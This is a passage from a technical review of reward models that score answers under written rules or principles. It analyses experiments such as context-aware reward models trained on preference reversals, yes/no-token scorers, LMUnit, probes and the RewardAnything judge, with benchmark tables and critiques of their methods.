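$$\Big|\sum_z p(z)\,m^*(z) - \sum_z \hat p(z)\,m(z)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z)\,\big|m^*(z) - m(z)\big| \;+\; \sum_z |m(z)|\,\big|p(z) - \hat p(z)\big|$$

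The proof adds and subtracts $\sum_z p(z)\,m(z)$ on the left and applies the triangle inequality. The first sum on the right is the error in judging the answers within each context. The second is the error in choosing the context, and this error counts for more when the model's margin in that context is large.

In the Python example, suppose the brief answer's true margin is +2 for users who want brevity and −2 for users who want detail. If 70% want brevity, the overall margin is +0.8. A model that scores perfectly in each context but estimates that only 40% want brevity gives a margin of −0.4 and ranks the wrong answer higher. The whole error of 1.2 comes from misestimating how common each context is. If a developer supplies the correct rule, that source of error disappears, and any remaining error depends on how well the model scores answers under the rule.

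The bound does not show that adding context always helps. A context such as "the preferred response is the first one" makes judging trivial, but choosing that context is as hard as the original problem. The bound also concerns the size of the margin, so a small error can still reverse the ranking of two nearly equal responses.

### Pairs built to reverse

Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal data to measure and train the second step. It has 10,167 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two answers and two criteria, and each criterion favours a different answer. For example, one prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers nutrition and the history of the dish, and the second covers its commercial success. A criterion about nutritional and historical facts favours the first answer, while one about economic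 impact favours the second.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria and the answers. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, excluding questions with a single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chose from a random selection of 40 categories, such as cultural sensitivity or economic feasibility. It was instructed to write criteria that were independent of each other rather than direct opposites, and two high-quality answers. It then checked its proposals and rejected many of them.

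A second version of the data replaces each criterion with a short scenario that describes who is asking and why. The scenario is meant to imply the criterion without stating it. Pitis and colleagues checked 100 examples of each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

These choices make the test clean but fairly easy, as Pitis and colleagues acknowledge. Two good answers with different strengths will often have a small default margin, so a modest rule effect can reverse their order. A model may also do well largely by matching words, since the answer that fits the nutrition criterion uses the word "nutritional". The training and test data share no prompts, but their criteria come from the same writer and the same categories. Under the conditions set out earlier, this is a test on new rules from a familiar pool.

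### What the scalar models scored

Pitis and colleagues tested two scalar models trained without rules, UltraRM and Mistral RM. They then fine-tuned Mistral RM on one randomly chosen side of each training pair, in both the criteria and the scenario versions. To the training data they added 13,333 ordinary UltraFeedback comparisons with generic contexts such as "Overall quality". Training was a single pass over about 34,000 examples and took roughly eight hours on one GPU. They call the result a context-aware reward model (CARM), and they made a smaller one from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model.

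The table gives accuracy with the context supplied. Without it, the models scored between 49% and 57% on all three tests, close to chance. Multifaceted Bench, which Lee and colleagues built, uses system prompts as its contexts, meaning the general instructions a developer gives a chatbot. CARM's training data contained no examples from that source, so the last column is the harder test of transfer.

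| Model | Kind | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | Scalar head, no training on rules | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | Scalar head, no training on rules | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | Scalar head, trained on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Gemma RM (2B) | Scalar head, no training on rules | 76.1% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
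| Gemma CARM (2B) | Scalar head, trained on reversals | 96.8% | 90.9% | 68.1% |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | Judge trained on criteria | 79.9% | 67.5% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Base language model | 67.9% | 63.4% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | General judge | 85.0% | 74.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | Base language model | 72.6% | 66.9% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | General judge | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
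| GPT-4 Turbo | General judge | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The scalar models did surprisingly well without any training on rules. UltraRM and Mistral RM both beat Prometheus-2, a judge trained on 300,000 examples with criteria, and came within a few points of GPT-4 Turbo. This is consistent with the argument about the loss. Ordinary training gives a head no reason to learn to use a separate rule, but the language model beneath the head could already process instructions. Ordinary preference data also include many requests that contain instructions, such as "write this formally", and answers that follow them tend to be preferred. A rule at the start of the prompt may work much like an instruction in the request.

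Fine-tuning on reversals raised Mistral RM's accuracy on criteria from 86.7% to 98.5%. Humans agree with the labels at about the same rate, so this test can hardly measure further progress. Accuracy rose more on scenarios, from 74.9% to 96.2%, and by 10.8 points on Multifaceted Bench. Using the earlier formula for accuracy and the rule-blind baseline, we can estimate that Mistral RM followed the system prompt in about a third of Multifaceted Bench cases before fine-tuning and a little over half afterwards. The labels in that dataset may be noisier, because it wasn't designed for such comparisons.

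CARM did better than GPT-4 Turbo and the Llama models, but these judges had to score each answer separately and without written reasoning, so the comparison is little evidence about judges that reason first. GPT-4 Turbo also gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, and Pitis and colleagues broke its ties at random, which lowers its accuracy when it gives two good answers the same rating. For the Llama models, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by probability, which makes ties rare.

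Pitis and colleagues also added contexts to datasets whose preferences were not designed to depend on them. With a short context for each category, CARM's accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9% on a small set about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 83.8% to 87.1% on the original RewardBench. For votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots, GPT-4 Turbo guessed the voter's criterion, which raised CARM's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 Turbo could see which answer the voter had chosen, its criterion raised CARM's accuracy to 90.9%. That figure is inflated, since a criterion written with knowledge of the winner can reveal the winner. Still, the contrast fits the error bound, because a model that judges well under a given rule gains little when the rule is a poor guess.

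### Nonsense and bad answers

The reversal pairs rarely set a rule against a strong default preference. Pitis and colleagues' rule that calls for bad answers, which the previous section introduced, does exactly that. Its effect is easier to compare across models if we assume that the rule reverses a model's ranking in a share $s$ of cases and leaves it alone in the others. If $A$ is the model's agreement with the original preferences without the rule and $A'$ its agreement with the rule, then

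$$A' = (1-s)A + s(1-A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{A - A'}{2A - 1}$$

The table shows agreement without and with the rule, followed by $s$. The values of $s$ are calculated from Pitis and colleagues' figures and are rough, because reversals are probably more common among near-ties.

| Model | Chatbot Arena, agreement | $s$ | Preference Bench, agreement | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 77.1% → 71.9% | 10% | 88.8% → 46.7% | 54% |
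| Mistral RM (7B) | 77.6% → 64.8% | 23% | 89.4% → 50.5% | 49% |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 77.2% → 51.8% | 47% | 91.3% → 29.3% | 75% |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 70.6% → 61.8% | 21% | 95.0% → 71.1% | 27% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 72.7% → 69.8% | 6% | 88.3% → 86.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 77.8% → 35.2% | 77% | 91.6% → 30.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% → 39.3% | 74% | 85.4% → 30.9% | 77% |

On Chatbot Arena, the scalar models without rule training and the small judges mostly kept their default preference. On Preference Bench, the two scalar models fell to about chance, while the small judges still mostly preferred the good answers. The scalar head does not seem to have been what kept the models from following the rule, because judges of this size, which give their verdicts as text, were no more responsive to it.

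CARM's results are more informative because its training criteria all described reasonable things to want from an answer, so a rule that rewards poor quality is both unfamiliar to it and opposed to its default. CARM reversed an estimated three-quarters of its rankings on Preference Bench and about half on Chatbot Arena, while the large judges reversed about three-quarters on both. CARM therefore followed an unfamiliar kind of rule to some extent, but it fell well short of the larger models on Chatbot Arena's real votes. The difference in size could explain this gap, since the Llama judge is at least ten times as large as CARM.

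The nonsense rule gave similar results on Chatbot Arena. UltraRM's agreement stayed at 71.8% and Mistral RM's at 66.7%, while CARM's fell to 53.5%, close to the ideal of 50%. The rule asks for random ratings, but a scalar head gives the same score every time it reads the same text, so it can only satisfy the rule by producing scores unrelated to quality.

Pitis and colleagues' user profiles are a gentler test of whether written context can override a reward model's default preferences. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the reversal test set as five imagined users would, following a written profile of each. For a user who likes creative, story-like answers, CARM agreed with the labels in 31.3% of cases without the profile and 81.5% with it. For a second user, agreement rose from 37.0% to 80.1%. CARM must therefore have used the profiles, which are long descriptions that never mention the prompt being judged.

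### The head or the training data

Pitis and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on what makes a scalar model follow rules. They kept the model and training settings fixed and changed only the data. They trained one version of Mistral RM on 40,000 examples from the Preference Collection, the training set that accompanies Preference Bench. Every example has a written criterion, but judging by Preference Bench, the better answer is usually clear without it. A model could therefore probably fit most of these examples by learning a default preference and ignoring the criterion.

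That version improved from 86.7% to 90.8% on the reversal test's criteria but fell from 67.9% to 64.1% on Multifaceted Bench, where CARM, trained on somewhat fewer examples, reached 78.7%. Neither model had trained on Multifaceted data, so the gap of more than 14 points can't come from familiarity with the test's source. The gap supports the argument about the loss, that written criteria in the training data help much less when they seldom change which answer wins.

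A third mixture combined the Preference Collection, UltraFeedback and Multifaceted training data, which pairs the same user prompt with several system prompts. A model trained on this mixture saw no examples from the reversal data but scored 93.1% on the reversal data's criteria and 86.1% on its scenarios, so the benefit doesn't depend on one dataset's style. In both useful sources, the same request appears with different contexts that call for different answers.

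Scalar heads can follow written rules, and in these experiments the training data mattered more than the choice between a head and a judge. On Multifaceted Bench, the three Mistral models with identical heads and no Multifaceted training ranged from 64.1% to 78.7%. Without training on reversals, the 7B and 13B scalar models scored about as well as the instruction-tuned judges. But Pitis and colleagues did not train a judge on the same reversals, so their results don't show whether such a judge would have outperformed CARM. *Omni-Reward*, discussed in a later section, trained both kinds of model on shared data and so provides a closer comparison.

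The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger judges now exist. GPT-4 Turbo generated the reversal data, which are in English and cover single exchanges, and it also wrote many of the contexts in the other tests. A scalar model that does well on them has learned to apply criteria as GPT-4 Turbo does, which may differ from how the person who wrote a rule would apply it.

### Past comparisons in place of a rule

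Some developers condition a reward model on a user's earlier choices when they have no written description of what the user wants. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies scalar models of this kind. The prompt contains four earlier comparisons, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, and the model scores a new answer for the same user. A failure here shows how a model can come to depend on added text without using the part that matters. Because the comparisons are examples rather than written rules, it does not show that a scalar head would fail to follow a sentence such as "prefer brevity".

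Wang and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of the past comparisons without changing the answers. They kept a swap only if every simulated user consistent with the new labels would prefer the other answer in the new pair. The models changed just 14.05% of their initially correct predictions.

The models did use the examples, though. One dataset had two simulated users, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty. On this dataset, a model based on the small Qwen2.5-0.5B had a training accuracy of 48.44% without the examples and 97.06% with them, but its accuracy on new prompts was only 53.33%.

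The limit of the $\log 2$ argument can explain this combination of results. The two users' preferences seem to cancel in the training data, since a model without the examples does no better than chance. The model therefore had to use the added text to fit the data, and it did. Wang and colleagues suspect that it relied on superficial cues in the old prompts and answers. For example, it could have memorised which winner goes with each combination of comparisons. Each case contains four comparisons drawn from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations, so nearly every training case has its own. Memorising these pairings would not help the model judge answers to a new prompt.

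Adding an instruction did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues told the model, during training and testing, to pay attention to the labels and reward the traits of the chosen answers. The flip rate rose from 6.83% to 8.98% on the dataset with two users and fell from 20.82% to 8.17% on one with four. The models had only 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, and larger ones might make better use of both the examples and the instruction.

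Their own method writes the preferences into the model's weights just before it scores a new answer. For each past comparison, it takes the internal activations at the end of the chosen answer, $\mathbf{k}^+$, and of the rejected one, $\mathbf{k}^-$. It then changes a weight matrix $W$ in some of the layers:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{k}^+ - \mathbf{k}^-)^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size and $\mathbf{v}$ is a vector derived from the reward head's weights. Roughly, the update raises a new answer's score if its activations resemble those of the chosen answers and lowers it if they resemble those of the rejected answers. The update is a simple formula, so the model needs no further gradient training for each user.

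Swapping all the labels changes the sign of every update. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single-layer block, this exactly reverses the change in the margin between two new answers. If the original examples moved the margin from $m_0$ to $m_0 + d$, the reversed examples move it to $m_0 - d$. The ranking still reverses only if $d$ is larger than the default margin, but the direction of the effect no longer depends on what the model has learned about the words "chosen" and "rejected". The final score still comes from a linear reward head. The average flip rate rose to 77.81%. With the Qwen model, accuracy on new prompts rose from 53.33% to 75.40% for two users, but only from 60.46% to 64.00% for four.

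This update needs labelled comparisons and can't use a written rule directly. Pitis and colleagues instead had GPT-4 Turbo turn a user's comparisons into a written profile and gave the profile to CARM as context. CARM's average agreement with the five imagined users was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two comparisons, 76.2% with one based on 32, and 80.3% with the original profiles. A scalar model that has learned to use descriptions can therefore benefit from past choices if another model first describes them in writing. CARM is much larger than Wang and colleagues' models and the data differ, so the two studies don't show how much of CARM's success is due to the written form.

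## Scoring a rule with a single yes-or-no token

Pitis and colleagues taught a reward head to respond to written criteria. In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA instead used many written principles to train the yes/no scorer introduced earlier. Reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" takes about as much compute as generating one word.

Suppose the scorer reads the question about learning Python, the brief answer and the principle "conciseness". It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 and "No" a probability of 0.05, with the remaining 0.10 on other words. The reward is log 0.85 − log 0.05 = log 17, or about 2.83. The table continues the example with illustrative numbers.

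| Principle | Answer | p(yes) | p(no) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Brief | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.83 |
| Conciseness | Detailed | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
| Thoroughness | Brief | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| Thoroughness | Detailed | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |

The brief answer leads by 3.53 under "conciseness" and trails by 3.11 under "thoroughness", so this scorer follows both rules.

In the documentation for its released scorer, NVIDIA (2025) reports scores for two answers to the question "What is 1+1?" under the principle "correctness". The answer "1+1=2" scores 4.875 and "1+1=3" scores −4.875, which correspond to odds of about 131 to 1 for "Yes" and 131 to 1 against it, respectively.

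### Why the reward is not just the verdict

The log-odds carry more information than a reward of 1 for an answer that gets a "Yes" and 0 for any other answer. This matters because Wang and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the result for four answers that all probably satisfy the rule.

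| p(yes) | Rescaled reward from the verdict | Rescaled reward from p(yes) | Rescaled reward from the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | +1.13 | +1.53 |
| 0.95 | 0 | +0.56 | +0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −1.55 | −1.18 |

With bare verdicts, all four answers pass, so the trained model learns nothing from them. Using p(yes) pushes the model hardest away from the worst answer, while using the log-odds pushes it hardest towards the best one. Wang and colleagues simulated groups of 16 answers. Answers with a p(yes) within 0.01 of zero or one had about 3.4 times the average influence on training under the log-odds, compared with 1.9 times under p(yes). This extra influence is useful if the scorer is usually right when it is confident, but it also means that the scorer's confident mistakes have the most influence.

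Subtracting the group average also cancels the term $a$ from the earlier decomposition, such as a general leaning towards "Yes".

### Yes-or-no rules from written feedback

Wang and colleagues found no existing dataset of answers labelled under many yes-or-no principles, so they made one from HelpSteer3, a public NVIDIA dataset. It has 40,821 prompts with two answers each, and up to three people wrote a paragraph of feedback on each answer. The language model DeepSeek V3 turned this feedback into principles. For example, a reviewer might praise a coding answer for giving the full corrected program, which yields a "yes" for one principle, but complain that it lacks comments, which yields a "no" for another.

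In early trials, the language model often invented principles that the feedback didn't contain. Wang and colleagues therefore had it quote a supporting passage before giving its verdict, and used a text-matching program to remove the 2.2% of principles whose quotation didn't resemble the feedback. They also dropped "helpfulness", which is an overall judgement, and the 13.8% of principles that an answer met only partially.

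The next, much stricter filter kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had mentioned a similar one. Because different annotators may call the same quality "correctness" or "accuracy", Wang and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns phrases into vectors, to measure how close two principles are in meaning. About 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles survived, or 33,000 when the three annotators' versions are counted as one. Three volunteers then checked 126 examples, and their majority view agreed with the extracted principle and verdict in 88.9% of cases.

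The similarity threshold of 0.8 gave the best results. A looser threshold of 0.7 left 95,000 examples, and the resulting scorer did 4.0 points worse on JudgeBench, a test of whether a reward model can recognise correct answers. A stricter threshold of 0.9 left 11,000 examples, and that scorer did 2.6 points worse. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so 2.6 points is about nine pairs.

Fitting these data depends less on the rule than fitting Pitis and colleagues' reversal pairs does. The feedback that survived the filters has 1.27 principles on average, so at least 73% of it has only one. Most answers therefore appear in training under a single principle, and their label never changes with the rule. A quality that three people independently mention also probably affected their overall opinion of the answer. A scorer could fit many of these examples by judging general quality, although it would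 still need the principle for cases such as an accurate answer that repeats itself.

### PrincipleBench and a model that never sees the principle

To test whether reward models follow principles, Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench from human labels collected for HelpSteer3 but not released. Annotators had marked whether answers had any of seven flaws, such as repetition or missing information. Wang and colleagues turned each flaw into a positive principle, such as "avoidance of repetition", and kept cases where all three annotators agreed and only one of the two answers satisfied the principle. This left 487 pairs, none from the training data.

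The table compares the one-token scorer with a version that reasons in writing before answering "Yes" or "No", and with a Bradley–Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained on similar data. The Bradley–Terry model receives no principle. The reported percentages imply the number of pairs in each row.

| Principle | Pairs | One-token scorer | Reasoning version | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
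| Adherence to prompt requirements | 150 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy of facts | 94 | 89.4% | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| Completeness of essential information | 89 | 92.1% | 82.0% | 88.8% |
| Alignment with prompt | 59 | 94.9% | 79.7% | 89.8% |
| Avoidance of repetition | 39 | 100% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Clarity of expression | 32 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Language compliance | 24 | 87.5% | 100% | 83.3% |
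| All pairs | 487 | 91.6% | 83.8% | 89.5% |

The Bradley–Terry model scores 89.5% without using the principle, so adding one can raise accuracy by at most 10.5 points. The one-token scorer got 446 pairs right and the Bradley–Terry model 436. A gap of ten pairs could easily be chance, unless the two models mostly fail on the same pairs. If the gap is real and we assume that both models have the same default preference, the earlier formula suggests that the scorer followed the principle in about a fifth of cases.

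The baseline is probably high because every principle describes a desirable quality. An answer that misses essential information or strays from the prompt is usually worse overall, so a model with a good default preference will choose correctly without being given the principle. PrincipleBench is a reasonable test of whether a reward model detects a range of flaws. To test rule-following, the same human labels could supply pairs in which one answer is accurate but repetitive and the other is concise but wrong. A scorer would then have to prefer the first answer when the principle is accuracy and the second when the principle is avoiding repetition.

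### Who chooses the principle

On JudgeBench, the one-token scorer reached 76.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 68.9%. On RM-Bench, they scored 83.6% and 78.5% respectively. RM-Bench covers chat, maths, code and safety, and includes hard cases where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. These gains are larger than those on PrincipleBench, but the testers chose a principle for each category of question.

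To measure how much this choice matters, Wang and colleagues gave the same scorer one fixed principle, "accuracy of information", for all questions. Its JudgeBench accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, a difference of 19 pairs. The results by category cast doubt on one possible explanation for the drop, that a well-chosen principle tells the scorer what to look for.

| JudgeBench category | Chosen principle | With the chosen principle | With "accuracy of information" |
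|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "accuracy" | 74.0% | 70.1% |
| Reasoning | "ethical compliance" | 74.5% | 69.4% |
| Maths | "correctness of answer" | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| Coding | "instruction compliance" | 81.0% | 69.1% |

For the knowledge questions, the two principles mean nearly the same thing, yet accuracy differs by about four points. For the reasoning questions, "ethical compliance" worked better than "accuracy of information", even though it has no obvious connection to the task and the latter is more relevant. The scorer clearly responds to the wording of the principle, but these differences don't seem to come from its meaning. Each category has few pairs, so some of the differences may be noise.

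Wang and colleagues say they used the principle that best describes each category, but "ethical compliance" hardly seems the best description of logical reasoning. They may have tried several principles and kept the highest-scoring one, which would inflate the results, or their list may contain an error.

In RM-Bench's safety category, the choice of principle partly reveals the answer. Wang and colleagues used "safety compliance" for prompts that a model should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" for those it should answer. In ordinary use, prompts don't come sorted into these two kinds. With the fixed principle, accuracy on safety fell from 96.9% to 92.2%, close to the Bradley–Terry model's 91.4%. That drop accounts for about two-thirds of the scorer's overall decline on RM-Bench, from 83.6% to 81.9%. The safety results are still modest evidence that the scorer follows rules,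 because principles that favour refusing and complying did move the scores in the right direction.

Training a scorer on many principles may help somewhat even when it is then used with a single fixed principle. Wang and colleagues trained another scorer only on "helpfulness", and it reached 71.4% on JudgeBench and 79.9% on RM-Bench. With its principle fixed, the scorer trained on many principles did about as well on JudgeBench and two points better on RM-Bench. With a much smaller base model of 8 billion parameters, the scorer that takes principles beat its Bradley–Terry counterpart by only 1.1 points on each benchmark.

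### Reasoning before the yes or no

The reasoning version beat the one-token scorer on JudgeBench, with 81.4%, and on RM-Bench, with 86.2%. On PrincipleBench it scored 83.8%, nearly eight points below the one-token scorer and worse than every scalar model in the comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason learn mainly from maths, code and logic problems, where only correctness counts, and so give correctness too much weight when a principle concerns something else.

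The PrincipleBench results partly support this hypothesis. The reasoning version falls furthest behind the one-token scorer on repetition and on alignment with the prompt. But it also gets fewer factual accuracy pairs right than the Bradley–Terry model (79 of 94, compared with 86), which too much attention to correctness wouldn't explain.

The base models may matter too. The reasoning version is built on Qwen3-32B, which has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the base of the one-token scorer. The reasoning version also trained for three passes over the data instead of one. A one-token scorer based on Qwen3-32B would show how much of the gap comes from the reasoning.

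### What happened when the scores trained a model

Wang and colleagues used the reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B as a chat model. For each prompt, the scorer judged a group of answers under a principle taken from the human feedback on that prompt, but Qwen3-32B was not given the principle. Training raised Qwen3-32B's score from 44.0 to 55.6 on Arena Hard v2, where a language model compares answers to difficult questions with those of OpenAI's o3-mini. Training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it only to 47.5.

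The difference is much larger than the reported uncertainty, but it could have several causes. The reasoning version is better at recognising correct answers, and Arena Hard v2 consists mainly of coding and maths questions. The reasoning version also receives a principle that people mentioned when judging answers to the same prompt, while the Bradley–Terry model gets no such hint at this stage.

An appendix to *RLBFF* reports a run with the one-token scorer, but on a different starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

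| Model and reward | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning version | 55.6 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, Bradley–Terry model | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct before training | 5.7 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one-token scorer | 11.9 | 59.2 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the one-token run's lower final scores to the scorer's lack of reasoning. However, most of the gap existed before training, and the one-token scorer produced the larger gain on WildBench, a test based on real user requests. That gain doesn't show that the one-token scorer is the better reward either, because the weaker Llama model had more room to improve. The appendix has no Bradley–Terry run on Llama for comparison. To show that the principles themselves shape a trained model, an experiment would have to change only the principles.

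### Scores on a scale instead of yes or no

Some rules allow for degrees of compliance, and Wang and colleagues discarded those cases. In *LMUnit*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) described a scorer that can represent them. They call each rule a natural language unit test, after the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code. The model reads the test, the prompt and the answer, and gives a probability to each possible score $k$ from 0 to 6. Its output is the expected score:

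$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=0}^{6} k \cdot P(s = k)$$

If the probabilities are 0.1 for a score of 3, 0.6 for 4 and 0.3 for 5, the output is 4.2. Like a yes/no scorer, LMUnit can produce this number without writing any reasoning first.

Its training combines three losses. The first is the ordinary language modeling loss, which trains the model to produce the right words. The second is the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and a known rating. The third is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the difference between the expected scores of two answers. For some of the training data, a language model wrote tests for a prompt, then answers that satisfy each test to different degrees. Training on these answers teaches the scorer to separate answers under one test, but doesn't by itself require it to rank them differently when the test changes.

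Saad-Falcon and colleagues varied the training data but kept the same base model, Llama 3.1 70B. Scores on FLASK and BiGGen Bench, two tests with fine-grained criteria, are correlations between a model's ratings and reference ratings, multiplied by 100. RewardBench measures accuracy on general preferences.

| Training data | FLASK | BiGGen Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, with ratings on five fixed qualities | 57.0 | 42.3 | 91.3% |
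| The same, plus Prometheus data with written rubrics | 64.9 | 59.3 | 91.4% |
| The same, plus new synthetic data with rubrics | 71.6 | 67.9 | 91.7% |

Adding written criteria greatly improved results on the tests with specific criteria but hardly changed general preference accuracy. This result, from a model that scores with word probabilities, agrees with Pitis and colleagues' finding that training data matter a great deal for rule-following. The later rows also use more data in total, which may explain some of the improvement.

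LMUnit can score with or without first writing a rationale. Its average across the same three tests was 77.1 without a rationale and 70.0 with one. Further training, in which the model learned to prefer rationales that led to correct scores, raised the average with a rationale only to 71.1. Both conditions use the same base model, so a difference in base models can't explain the gap, as it might in *RLBFF*. But LMUnit learned to write rationales mostly by imitation, so the result may not apply to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues planned to test LMUnit on their benchmarks, but its public model pages were still empty.

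### Is the yes-minus-no direction the right one?

A yes/no scorer projects the last hidden state onto a direction set by the words "yes" and "no", but a trained layer might find a better direction. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They asked Qwen3 models whether an answer satisfies a criterion and extracted the judgement in three ways: from a written verdict, from the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and with a probe. They trained only the probe, a linear classifier that takes a hidden state as input.

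The table shows agreement with GPT-4o's labels on two datasets. Agreement on PointRubric is measured by weighted accuracy. Agreement on RaR-Science-Static, a set of science questions, is measured by macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Model and dataset | Written verdict | Yes/no log-probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, PointRubric | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 |
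| 8B, PointRubric | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| 1.7B, RaR-Science-Static | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 8B, RaR-Science-Static | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The probe did best throughout, so the hidden states contained information about the criteria that the untrained "yes" and "no" directions did not capture. The probe's advantage nearly disappeared for the 8B model on PointRubric. Xie and colleagues wrote or collected separate criteria for each question and kept the test questions out of training, so the probe had to work on criteria it hadn't seen.

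The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on GPT-4o labels and had its pass mark tuned on a separate set of questions. The yes/no method always used a pass mark of zero, so a general bias towards "Yes" would lower its accuracy. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training their scorer on the same yes-or-no question they later use for scoring.

A method can also agree well with the labels without using each criterion. PointRubric has four answers per question, including one that satisfies every criterion and one written to satisfy few of them. A probe that detected only overall quality would get most labels right for these two answers. A baseline that doesn't see the criteria would show how much of the 0.875 depends on them.

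The probe's scores were still useful as a training reward. Training with a Qwen3-1.7B probe raised a model's score on science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when training with an 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts.

### When the wording turns negative

A yes-or-no question makes it easy to state a rule negatively, and this can cause errors. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares positive and negative wordings of the same rule for judges of Korean customer support conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict on 14.6% of these pairs when the rules were written in Korean and 7.3% when they were in English. One rule required the counsellor to summarise the conversation in the final turn. The negative version said that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Given this double negative, judges reported a violation and cited the counsellor's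 summary as the reason.

Reversing a rule's meaning is the harder test. Bagaria and colleagues gave a pass/fail judge reversed medical criteria, and it usually kept its verdict. But the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which had no special training on rules, and they used its verdicts instead of its log-odds. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a 70B model trained on 1,414 principles would behave.

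Apparently no one has published a test that reverses the rule for a trained yes/no scorer. NVIDIA has released its model, so such a test would be easy to run. A good place to start is "avoidance of repetition", on which the scorer got all 39 pairs right. If it follows the principle, its scores should change sign under "presence of repetition", and the repetitive answer should score higher. A scorer that has only learned to penalise repetition whenever a principle mentions it would also have got all 39 pairs right, but it would still give the less repetitive answers higher scores after the reversal.

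## Judges trained to reason from a supplied rule

Yu and colleagues released the judge RewardAnything in 2025. Given a rule and a list of answers, it reasons in writing, then scores and ranks the answers under that rule. They started from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter general language model that can already attempt this task when asked. To improve it through training, they needed many lists of answers, each correctly ranked under a stated rule.

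### Labels that depend on a rule

The 200 principles that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand cover logic, content, structure, style and tone. One favours answers with illustrative examples, and another favours clear language without jargon. They kept 50 of the principles out of training and based a benchmark called RABench on them.

For each combination of a principle and a prompt, ten language models were each told to follow the principle and wrote an answer. The models differ greatly in ability, and some have only about a billion parameters, so their answers follow the principle to different degrees.

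Four strong models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for adherence to the principle and ranked the list. An algorithm combined the rankings by looking for the longest sequence of answers whose order enough of the models supported, for example three out of four. A model supported placing one answer above another if it gave the first at least as high a score.

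The published pseudocode has a flaw in how it treats answers that fall outside this sequence. Suppose the four models give these scores, which are illustrative:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The models split two against two on B and C, so no agreed sequence can contain both. The algorithm picks A, B, D and then adds C at the end. The final ranking therefore places D above C, although all four models scored C higher. The label's scores come from a single model, here Model 1, so they contradict the label's ranking. If the real code matches the pseudocode, answers the models disagree on will often be ranked too low.

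For RABench, two people checked every ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted. The two agreed on 89% of rankings, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.57. Assuming both accepted rankings at the same rate, each rejected about 15%, and roughly a fifth of the rankings had at least one objection. The final benchmark has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The training set has about 4,000 lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs, but nobody checked its labels in this way, so a similar share may be questionable.

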